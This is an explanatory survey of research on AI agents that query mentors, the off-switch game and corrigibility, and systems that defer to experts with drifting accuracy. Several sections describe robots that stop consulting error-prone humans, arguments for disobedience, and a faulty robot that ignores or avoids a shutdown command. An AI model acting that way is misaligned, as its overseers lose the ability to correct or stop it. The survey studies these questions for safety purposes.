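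The proof uses the fact that the agent learns only from the mentor's actions. Its behaviour therefore cannot depend on the payoffs, so the bound on catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues pick payoff functions that represent the chances of moving from one state to another, which limits how far the states the agent visits can drift from those the mentor would visit. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the lost reward is then at most T + 1 times the regret for catastrophe.

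The new algorithm also needs fewer queries than the old one, in exchange for somewhat more regret:

| Dimensions | Queries per million rounds, 2024 | Agent's chance relative to the mentor's, 2024 | Queries per million rounds, 2025 | Agent's chance relative to the mentor's, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 99% | 32,000 | 97% |
| 2 | 251,000 | 94% | 100,000 | 90% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 60% | 534,000 | 59% |

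These figures again leave out constants and logarithms. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions. With ten dimensions, the share of rounds in which the system asks for help falls to 10% only after 10²² rounds, which would take more than 300,000 years at a billion decisions per second.

### A mentor who never changes

In both papers, inputs may depend on everything that has happened, and in the 2024 model the payoffs may also change from round to round. The mentor's policy is fixed and deterministic in both, so the same input always gets the same action. Ebtekar and Cohen allow mentors whose actions depend on the whole history, as do the pessimistic agent's theorems.

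Designers could fit a tiring mentor into the model by making the number of hours on shift part of the input. The mentor's policy is then fixed again, because the same spot seen in the second hour and in the ninth counts as two different inputs, which can perhaps get different answers. Going from one dimension to two raises the 2025 figure from 32,000 queries to 100,000. The agent would also get worse late in the shift, because its task is to match the mentor and it would learn to ignore the spots that a tired radiologist ignores.

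Random slips violate the assumption that the human follows a deterministic policy. For example, a radiologist who knows the right answer may occasionally click the wrong button. If the slip happens on a query about an unfamiliar input, the algorithm stores the wrong action as a precedent. The agent doesn't repeat the mistake at once, because it acts on what Hedge proposes. But if Hedge later proposes the wrong action for a similar input, the distance check finds the stored slip and allows the action.

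The 2025 algorithm queries the mentor less because it relies more on the mentor being consistent. Its bound assumes that one policy on the list agrees with every answer the mentor gives. In the version that Plaut and colleagues write out in full, each disagreement therefore cuts a policy's weight by almost two thirds. When the mentor makes a mistake, the correct policy loses that much weight, and the policies that share the error gain relative to it.

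Local generalization is an assumption about the world that also limits how the mentor may be wrong. Suppose a radiologist calls patients back for spots above 5 mm and ignores smaller ones. The distance between two spots just either side of 5 mm is almost zero, so the formula requires ignoring and calling back to be almost equally safe there. That holds if the risk of ignoring a spot begins to rise at 5 mm. It fails if the risk begins at 3 mm and ignoring a 5 mm spot is already dangerous. The theorem therefore covers a mentor who ignores every spot, however bad that is, but not one who starts calling patients back too late. Plaut and colleagues show that ordinary smoothness of the risk is enough for local generalization when the mentor is optimal.

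The assumption also depends on how the designers measure similarity. If the risk jumps for any spot above 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not similar in the relevant sense, though their sizes are close. The algorithm only needs to find the nearest precedent under a suitable measure, but that measure must be exact. In their future work section, Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. They also suggest starting the agent with a set of past cases, which would spare the mentor many queries, and they hope to drop the requirement that the agent know the policy class. They do not propose allowing for a mentor who makes mistakes or changes.

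### Small errors over a million rounds

The regret bound compares the agent with a mentor who acts in every round. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round gets through a million rounds without one with probability (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The agent needs the mentor in only a fraction of those rounds, but its benchmark is still 37%, so an agent with zero regret would fail in nearly two runs out of three.

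| Mentor's risk per round | Mentor's chance of getting through a million rounds | Agent's chance at a regret of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 35% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 94% |

Part of the mentor's risk may be unavoidable, because the payoff depends on the situation as well as the choice, and some patients have cancers that no radiologist could have caught. Regret includes both bad luck and bad judgment, and the agent can't tell them apart because it never sees a payoff. If the mentor is wrong about a whole kind of spot, the agent has no evidence from which to learn better.

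Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, meaning that the payoff of the mentor's action is close to 1 in every round. If no such mentor exists, they write, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether."

This is sound advice, but "close to 1" is too loose a standard for long runs. A payoff of 0.999999 is close to 1, and it produced the 37%. To keep the mentor's total risk below 1%, the risk per round has to stay below 0.01/T, which is one in 100 million for a million rounds. Confirming with 95% confidence that a person meets this standard would take about 300 million decisions without a catastrophe, or about 570 years at one decision a minute, day and night.

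The advice is more practical when runs are short or each decision carries little risk. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk per round would have a 99.9% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. But the theorems need long runs, because the share of rounds with queries falls only as T grows. The long runs that make the agent self-sufficient also increase the total risk from the mentor's errors.

### When no one answers

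The protocol does not cover unanswered queries. Suppose that 1% of queries went unanswered in the one-dimensional example. Losing some of the 100,000 random checks would only make Hedge learn a little more slowly. Losing 100 of the 10,000 queries about unfamiliar inputs would be worse, because in those rounds the agent has no nearby precedent for the action that Hedge proposes, so nothing limits the harm from taking it.

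Plaut and colleagues suggest learning without a mentor as a subject for future work, since a mentor "may not always be available". Liaw and Plaut (2025) study this problem in *Learning When Not to Learn*. They argue that giving each AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows, and that even a system whose supervisor will arrive later has to act safely until then.

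In each round, the agent can either abstain, which always earns 0, or commit to a policy that it learned earlier, which earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The earlier policy works on familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar. The agent learns nothing from a round in which it abstains.

They prove that caution is necessary, because an algorithm that commits in the first round whatever the input can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. They also prove that caution can't always ensure a good result. Suppose every input in a run of a million rounds lies at a distance of a million from anything familiar. Committing always earns 1 in one possible world and loses 999,999 in another. Committing once in the second world loses about as much as an algorithm would miss out on by never committing in the first, so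 no algorithm does well in both.

Between these extremes, their algorithm draws a trusted region around familiar inputs. It commits inside the region unless the evidence shows that committing does harm, and it abstains everywhere else. If the inputs all come from one fixed distribution, average regret per round goes to zero.

This replaces the human with a safe way of doing nothing. A program that handles payments can usually decline to send one. But a surgical robot during an operation, or a car in moving traffic, may have no harmless way to stop, so it may still need a person to help it. Liaw and Plaut's bound also worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the bounds for learners with a mentor do.

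### A mentor who is rarely right but never dangerous

An agent that can only match its mentor is limited by the mentor's skill. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can do much better than a clumsy mentor if the mentor is perfectly safe. Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor, and calls an advisor's policy ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that leads into a trap, which means an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run.
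- It takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability greater than ε.

With ε = 0.01, the mentor may do something pointless 98 times out of 100. If no action in a job leads into a trap, even a mentor who acts at random qualifies. An earlier, stricter version of the theory required the best action to be the mentor's most likely choice. Kosoy dropped that requirement in a 2017 essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*.

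The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves. At regular intervals it draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. If every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking the next action in the plan in the present state, the agent takes it, because the mentor never takes dangerous actions. Otherwise, the agent lets the mentor act and updates its beliefs. It drops hypotheses that become too improbable.

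Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant wants to open valve B. Under one of its hypotheses the operator, who is its mentor, sometimes opens B, and under another the operator never does, so the agent hands control to the operator. If the operator then opens B, that rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent may open B itself in that state from then on. The mentor therefore has to take the best action at least occasionally. If opening B is best but the operator never does it, the agent may never learn that it is safe.

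Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the mentor's skill no longer limits how well the learner can eventually do, but a less skilled mentor can slow learning. With ten possible actions, a mentor who takes the best one once in 1,000 times instead of once in ten raises the bound on regret by a factor of about 2.7 and the bound on handovers by a factor of about 19.

A long list of hypotheses raises the bound on regret more than a clumsy mentor does. The bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so a list of 100 multiplies it by 1,000. Leaving out the other factors, the agent would then have to plan about 10²⁰ steps ahead for the bound to fall to 1% of the maximum reward. Plaut and colleagues point out that Kosoy's method also requires a finite number of states and a Bayesian calculation that is intractable without strong assumptions. Unlike their own bounds,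 Kosoy's does not grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Like Cohen and Hutter's corollary, the condition on traps fails if the mentor has even a tiny chance of a slip. The agent's risk can then be far larger than the mentor's, because the agent tests only whether the mentor might take an action, however rarely. If every remaining hypothesis allows for the slip, the action passes the test, and the agent will take it whenever its current plan calls for it, which may be often.

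*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, another of Kosoy's 2017 essays, relaxes the condition for mentors in dangerous situations. It divides states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, where someone has averted it. In dangerous states the mentor may lose long-term value at a small rate, roughly the rate at which catastrophes occur. The regret then depends on that rate and on how long the best policy takes to end the danger.

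Suppose the danger has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, and the mentor can't end it. Over a million steps, the mentor alone has a 63% chance of failing. If the agent learns from the mentor which actions are safe and then ends the danger within 1,000 steps, its risk is about 0.1%. The mentor's small errors stop adding up because the agent shortens the time they have to occur. However, the mentor still has to be sane in the safe states, and a single accidental step into a trap there still violates that assumption.

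## The off-switch game with a human who makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would let a person switch it off. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The robot in the game waits for a human's decision only when it expects that decision to improve the outcome, whereas the learners in Plaut and colleagues' work and in Kosoy's ask a mentor for help without checking whether the mentor's answers are good.

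### Acting, waiting or switching off

Suppose a travel robot is considering moving a customer to an earlier flight. Let U be what the change is worth to her. She knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's sole aim is to get her the best outcome, and it has three options:

- It can act, rebooking without asking. She gets U.
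- It can propose the change and wait. She either lets it go ahead and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets a change worth U go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative, acting or switching off. A rational human approves the change when U is positive and refuses it when U is negative. Waiting for her replaces every loss with 0 and keeps every gain, so its expected value is at least E[U] and at least 0. With a rational human, Δ is therefore never negative, however confident the robot is, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

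Suppose the robot thinks the earlier flight is worth +10 with probability 0.8, because she would like to be home sooner, and −20 with probability 0.2, because she may have a meeting missing from her calendar. Rebooking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so Δ is 4.

### How much human error the robot tolerates

Now let her make the wrong choice with probability e, perhaps because she answers in a hurry on her phone. Waiting is then worth

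8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e

which beats 4 as long as e is below one third. If the robot learns more about her and lowers the probability of the bad case to 5%, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. The limit on e falls to 9.5%.

| Robot's probability that the change is bad | Value of acting | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 33% |
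| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

The human is the same in every row. As bad changes become rarer, she has fewer to catch, and more of her errors come from blocking good ones. The learning-to-defer rule is similar in that it also compares the human's chance of being right with the machine's.

Her two kinds of error need not be equally common. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that five numbers settle the robot's choice, whatever its distribution over U. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Let G be the expected gain from good cases (8 in the first example) and B the expected loss from bad ones (4). The robot prefers waiting to acting when

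B × P(she stops a bad change) > G × P(she blocks a good change)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/λ))

When λ is close to 0, the human is almost always right, and when it is very large, her choices are almost random. At λ = 10, she wrongly refuses 27% of the changes worth +10 and wrongly approves 12% of those worth −20. If the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that a change is worth −20, and otherwise it is worth +10, it waits for her decision, because the expected value is 5.4 for waiting and 4 for acting. If it thinks the chance is 5%, it acts, because the expected value is 8.5 for acting and 6.8 for waiting.

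A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human. If U is positive, waiting makes a difference only when she wrongly refuses, so Δ = −U(1 − π(U)), which is negative for anyone who ever errs. Such a robot waits only for a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

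For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

where π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which her approval becomes more likely as U rises. The part with σ² measures what the robot gains from her knowledge, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The part with |μ| is what the robot would lose if her interventions were as random as lightning.

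### Deference that evidence can remove

The robot defers because it has calculated that deferring is the better choice, so new evidence can lead it to stop. Suppose it assigns a 5% probability to the bad case, and the customer has told it that 8 of her first 100 answers were mistakes. At that 8% error rate, the robot waits for her. If she regrets 12 of the next 100 answers, her overall error rate rises to 10%, and the robot starts to rebook without asking. Plaut and colleagues' learner would keep asking her about unfamiliar cases, however often she was wrong.

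If the robot's beliefs are accurate, the human is better off on average when it acts without waiting for her. But acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 8.45, so she loses her veto for an average gain of 0.05.

Designers could encourage the robot to wait for the human by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that it strengthened the incentive to wait but reduced the robot's value to its user, and that this value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

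A designer can also produce an overconfident robot without meaning to. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a human's tastes from her choices, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter she prefers. The robot then decides whether to adopt a new recipe, keep the old one or let her choose. They proved that if her choices are noisy and the robot has no uncertainty about her tastes, deferring is never optimal. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of her tastes never deferred to her. They compare this robot to one that uses an ordinary neural network, and advise against building such robots with models that give no measure of uncertainty. They count every decision not to defer as disabling the off switch, which is a strong interpretation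 when the robot is only choosing a recipe.

The original game also assumes that asking the human carries no penalty and that there is only one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) questions both assumptions, as well as the assumption that the human is rational. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework in which a robot serves a human whose preferences it has to infer. Corrigibility means that a machine accepts correction, including shutdown.

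In the flight example with a 5% chance of the bad case, even a perfect human adds only 1 to the value of acting, so the robot stops asking if the burden of a question on her is more than 1. The loss of later work can also make asking the worse choice. Suppose the bad case has a 20% chance, she errs 20% of the time and she judges each proposal on its own. Waiting for her is worth 5.6 and acting is worth 4, but she switches the robot off in 32% of cases. If switching it off also ends later work worth more than 5, the robot does better by acting without asking. One more booking of the same kind is worth about 5.

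### The case for sometimes disobeying

On this view of deference, a robot that disobeys a mistaken human may be doing what it was designed to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the human's preferences from them and decides each time whether to obey. The robot's autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns compared with following every order. If the robot's model of the human is right, this advantage is never negative, and blind obedience is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational.

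The less rational the human is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying her, although it also learns more slowly from her noisy orders. In the long run, the robot does what she would have ordered if she never made mistakes, so it follows an order only when that order is the best one. Its obedience therefore declines as it learns, until it obeys only as often as her orders are right.

The robot can do worse than a blindly obedient one if its model leaves out something the human cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated a human who chose among ten actions according to ten features. Robots that knew of fewer features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that tracked irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still did better than a blindly obedient one. If a customer refused early flights because of a medical condition that the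 robot's model could not represent, the robot would mistake her refusals for random errors.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period, lasting ten orders in their simulation, in which the robot obeys everything. For each order, the robot estimates the human's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. An estimator that picks the preferences best supported by the order should nearly always agree with it, so frequent disagreement suggests that the robot's model lacks a feature. If that happens, the robot keeps obeying permanently. A robot with this trial period did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide when to obey, but think that for now they should "err on the side of obedience".

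A good robot may skip asking even if the human never errs. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side information that the other lacks. In their example, a person wants to delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and switching the robot off gives 0:

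| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, her best policy is to approve when she has version 2.0 and refuse when she has version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does best if the robot runs the 1.0 code without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly, and asks only about the 2.0 code, which can crash her computer. This raises the average payoff to 1.75.

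Giving her more information can make the robot ask her less often. In a variant with three system versions, showing her the full version number instead of its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the robot stops asking about one of the two kinds of code. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff may not include everything she wants, so a robot that skips the question to raise the payoff may still be worrying.

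Asking about everything has another drawback. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a game that penalizes the robot for asking and the human for overseeing. In one case, if the robot asks about both good and bad proposals, the human can't tell them apart. She then either approves both, which makes the question useless, or blocks both, which loses the good ones.

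### When the robot's own model is broken

These arguments for disobedience rely on the robot's beliefs being roughly right. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) analysed a robot that chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky route's value and tells the robot what to do. In one copy out of ten, a programmer has entered a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot calculates that the risky route is worth 2 or 54. This copy takes the risky route whatever the human says, because both values are greater than 1.

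This happens when the true value is −50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No game can earn more than 2, so the average result is a loss whatever she does. A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would be a mistake. Carey's robot assumes that she gives the best order more than 99% of the time, but its broken reward function never favours the safe route, whatever the robot believes about her preferences.

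If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, she can order the safe route and shut the robot down if it takes the other one. This strategy yields 1 with each of the nine sound copies out of ten and 0 with the faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a path that avoids the point where she can give the command, it takes that path and the average turns negative again.

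Changing the reward does not reliably fix this. A large reward for shutting down also makes a robot that is working correctly shut down, which makes it useless. A reward that exactly offsets what the robot loses by shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain, for example from using the button's parts for something else.

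Carey also found a gap in the trial period. If the robot's software treats two different actions as one, the robot sees the human choose that one action every time and concludes that it predicts her perfectly. After the trial, it may take the worse of the two every time.

Carey argues more broadly that designers most need the off switch when they have made a mistake elsewhere. The theorems on value-learning robots hold when the robot's prior and reward function are right, or when it is uncertain about everything that might matter, but reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and can override the rest of the system. The robot would also need some incentive to keep the module, and Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the same framework.

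### Waiting whatever the robot thinks of the human

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot five goals: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Waiting earns +1 on the deference goal, while acting alone or switching itself off earns −1. The designers weight this goal so heavily that gains on the other four combined cannot make up the difference.

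In the flight example, this robot waits at every error rate in the table. Nayebi proves that it waits for any human who chooses correctly with some probability p, however low. If the robot has learned only approximations of the five goals, its probability of breaking a safety rule stays within a bound proportional to the errors in learning and planning.

Nayebi also proves that a robot can be perfectly obedient and still do harm on average. In the first flight example, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which falls below 0 when her error rate e exceeds two thirds. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi borrows two conditions from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). The first is vigilance, which means that the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the robot continue would be worse than stopping it. The second is caution, which means that shutting the robot down does not leave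 her worse off than a neutral starting point. Without caution, a robot could make itself so indispensable that she would never dare to stop it.

A vigilant supervisor may stop the robot too often but never too seldom. Suppose she stops every bad rebooking and also refuses 15% of the good ones. If an obedient robot puts the chance of a bad rebooking at 5%, her expected payoff is about 8.1, so she benefits. A robot that reasons as in the off-switch game would bypass her, because at 5% it defers only if the chance that she blocks a good change is at most 10.5%. Overcautious supervisors can therefore safely oversee an obedient robot, but they are among the first people that a robot reasoning this way would stop consulting.

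Carey and Everitt describe the safety of such a system as a property of the robot and a particular human together. They also point out that the system needs constant supervision, which may be impractical. Overman and Bayati (2025) try to reduce this supervision in *The Oversight Game*. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees it. Her correction takes effect only if the agent asks while she is overseeing. Both learn by trial and error from penalties for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

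The first test used a grid with lava that was absent when the agent was trained. The simulated human knew nothing about the task and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to oversee there, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava. In the second test, two language models played the agent and the human, and safety violations fell.

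The human on the grid is clumsy but, like Kosoy's advisor, never makes a fatal move. If she sometimes chose lava, asking her would avoid fewer penalties, and the agent would have less reason to learn to ask. Its deference therefore depends on how reliably she avoids lava, even though it does not reason about her preferences.

The disagreement between the two camps is partly about how likely the robot's model is to be badly wrong. If the flight robot puts the probability of the bad case at 5% and the customer errs 20% of the time, waiting is worth 7.4 and acting 8.5, so a rule that makes the robot wait leaves her 1.1 worse off on average. If a bug has reversed the probabilities and the change is actually bad 95% of the time, acting is worth −18.5 and waiting −3.4, so the rule leaves her 15.1 better off. Overall, she benefits from the rule if the probability of such a bug is above about 6.8%.

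People who want the robot's deference to come from inference can reply that it should include that 6.8% in its own beliefs. Its probability of the bad case would then rise to 11%, it would tolerate an error rate of up to 20% from her, and it would wait for her without any special rule. The arithmetic is the same, but this approach works only for faults that the designers have thought of and described to the robot correctly, and a robot with Carey's sign error has no such doubt.

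## Experts whose accuracy changes during the day

The robot in the off-switch game uses a single error rate for its human, and the proofs for learners that ask for help assume a mentor whose policy never changes. Mou and colleagues study learning to defer without assuming that the expert's accuracy is constant. Their system tracks the expert's current reliability and gives her fewer cases when it falls.

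### How much experts drift

In one cited study, 197 radiologists read test mammograms. Specificity, the share of normal scans correctly called normal, was 82.74% for those who read between 8 and 10 a.m. and 71.70% for those who read between 10 a.m. and noon.

Fatigue probably does not explain this gap. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020), the radiologists each read 60 scans at conference workshops, and the researchers ruled out fatigue because the sessions lasted only two hours. Alshabibi, in *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms*, counts 197 assessments, one per radiologist, so the figures compare different people at different hours. Specificity was back at 81.39% in mid-afternoon, then fell to 73.95% after four o'clock. The readers' ability to find cancers did not change significantly.

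The other evidence comes from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Mou and colleagues found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of the session. Nine of them had passed the built-in attention checks. That is about one worker in 290, so drift this large was rare among attentive workers.

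Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who read the screening mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts chose their own pace and breaks. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, but the share of cancers they found did not change, so they raised fewer false alarms. In Norway, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, found that radiologists also raised fewer false alarms later in a batch, but detected slightly fewer cancers.

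In the Norwegian figures, specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9% between the 10th and the 150th scan in a batch, while sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 88.6% to 85.9%. Overall accuracy rose by about one point because nearly all scans are normal. A system that tracked only accuracy would therefore send more scans to a radiologist who was missing more cancers. To avoid this, designers would have to count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, which the standard team loss does not do.

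Studies disagree about how radiologists' performance changes during the day. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describes a study in which the odds of recall rose with every hour of the day, while *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* tested 69 radiologists at assigned hours and found no effect on accuracy. Designers therefore can't safely build a single fatigue curve into the system, which is a reason to learn each expert's pattern from her own record.

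### A deferral rule that depends on time

The optimal rule for an expert whose accuracy changes still compares her chance of being right with the model's, but uses her chance at time t. The model's chance stays fixed because Mou and colleagues assume that the task does not change. Tracking the expert's accuracy helps only if the one more likely to be right changes during the session. In the invented example of three kinds of scan, this happened for dense tissue but not for rare lesions.

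The system has two versions. The simpler one has a separate deferral output for each position in the sequence, so it can learn, for example, that a certain annotator is usually inaccurate by the 40th image. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases. At each step, the network receives the current image, this summary and a record of whether the expert's most recently checked answer was right.

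In training, the researchers have the expert's answer to every case, so this record is always up to date. In use, the expert sees only the cases the system defers. If the model keeps a case, nobody finds out whether she would have been right, so the network goes on using the last result it received.

Someone also has to establish the correct answer to each deferred case, which can take a long time. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 2,046 women whose cancer was found through symptoms within three years of screening. A system that relied on such diagnoses to identify a radiologist's misses would receive that feedback long after her shift.

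### Photographs, X-rays and tweets

The first experiment used CIFAR-10, the photograph collection that the workers' images came from. Mou and colleagues picked three of the 18 workers with large drops in accuracy and built a simulated expert from each one's accuracy curve, compressed to 50 steps. If the worker had been 70% accurate at a given step, the simulated expert had a 70% chance of being right, whatever the photograph showed. The researchers compared their system with standard learning to defer, which has no information about time.

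| Annotator | Standard system | Recurrent network | Network without feedback | Network's gain on real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.70% | 93.34% | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.66% | 93.62% | 1.8 points |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.84% | 94.80% | 0.8 points |

The version with separate outputs came within 0.14 points of the network for every annotator. The gain was largest for annotator 454, who was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. This worker passed only six of the ten attention checks, so is not one of the nine attentive workers in the opening evidence. The gain was smallest for annotator 54, whose accuracy changed more gradually.

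The last column comes from the only test with real human answers. Mou and colleagues replayed each worker's 200 answers in their original order, and the gains were close to the simulated ones, though the gain for annotator 54 was too small to distinguish from chance. This test shows that the method still works when a person finds some photographs harder than others. But the researchers had computed the training curve from the same 200 answers, so the test can't show whether a worker's next session would follow that curve.

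The second experiment used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with labels for 14 findings such as fractures. The simulated expert's accuracy followed a pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The trainees' preliminary reports matched the final ones less closely as the day went on, with a partial recovery around midday. The researchers scored the systems by AUROC, the probability that a scan with the finding gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a separate model for each weekday, average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 in the general group of trainees and from 0.774 to 0.806 in the emergency department. The gains were largest on findings the model detected poorly on its own.

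These gains depend on exaggerated drift. Mou and colleagues first scaled the curve to the accuracy of real radiologists, between 69.5% and 88.5%, and found the changes too small to affect the deferral decision over the week. They then doubled the differences between weekdays and multiplied the swings within each day by six for the general group and by three for the emergency department. In the general group, this turned a drop of 5 points below an expert's daily average into a drop of 30 points. They call the result a stress test, not an estimate of real performance. The experiment shows that the system can follow an expert whose accuracy drifts strongly, but the small changes at realistic accuracy suggest that a normal working week may not need such a system.

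The third experiment used artificial drift in the experts' accuracy. The task was to classify 24,783 tweets, in sequences of ten, as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The model alone was about 88% accurate.

| Expert's accuracy over ten tweets | Standard system | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from 100% to 55% | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Rises from 85% to 99%, then falls towards 60% | 91.14% | 92.48% |
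| Rises from 65% to about 94% with practice | 93.03% | 93.90% |

Every accuracy curve crosses the model's accuracy at least once, and tracking can help only when this happens. The results do not show how often real experts' accuracy crosses the model's.

### What the feedback adds

Most of the gain came from the daily accuracy pattern the network learned in training. On CIFAR-10, when the expert followed that pattern, feedback on her answers added at most 0.36 points, with a standard error of 0.21. The gain fell to 0.15 points when feedback reached the network only every tenth step. Wrong or missing feedback reduced the gain less than late feedback did. When 30% of the feedback was false, the gain was still 0.27 points.

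Feedback matters more when the expert departs from the pattern. Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, without retraining the system. During the dip, feedback added 0.58 points for annotator 454, 0.39 for annotator 1004 and 0.20 for annotator 54. Even with feedback, the network's lead over the standard system shrank from 2.15 to 0.74 points for annotator 1004 and from 0.90 to 0.15 for annotator 54. Without feedback, the network fell slightly behind the standard system for annotator 54.

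They also extended the sequences to 60 steps, ten more than in training, and held the expert's accuracy at a new level for those last ten. With annotator 54, the network fell 1.58 points behind the standard system when the expert's accuracy dropped by 10 points. With annotator 1004, it fell behind when the expert improved, trailing by 0.52 points after a 10-point gain. The simpler, less adaptive version, which reused its last deferral output, was more robust in these tests and stayed ahead of the standard system in every case.

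### When the system stops asking

Because the system gets feedback only on the cases it defers, it corrects an overestimate of the expert's accuracy more easily than an underestimate. It keeps deferring when its estimate is too high, and her errors then bring the estimate down. If the estimate is too low, the system stops deferring and gets no evidence that she has improved. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers cannot detect the expert's recovery.

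Suppose the model is 80% accurate on dense-tissue scans and the radiologist is usually 88% accurate. After a bad morning, the system estimates her accuracy at 70% and reads all of these scans itself. If she is back to normal after lunch, the system makes 8 more errors per 100 scans than she would. A network trained on data in which she recovers after lunch may start deferring to her again at that time. But if she was ill that morning and recovers at an unusual time, it can't rely on that pattern to decide when to resume.

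The travel robot in the off-switch game has the same problem. Once the customer's mistakes have led it to rebook flights without asking, it gets no more answers from her unless she volunteers them, so she could permanently lose her veto after a temporary run of bad answers. Plaut and colleagues' learner avoids this problem because it keeps asking however often the mentor errs.

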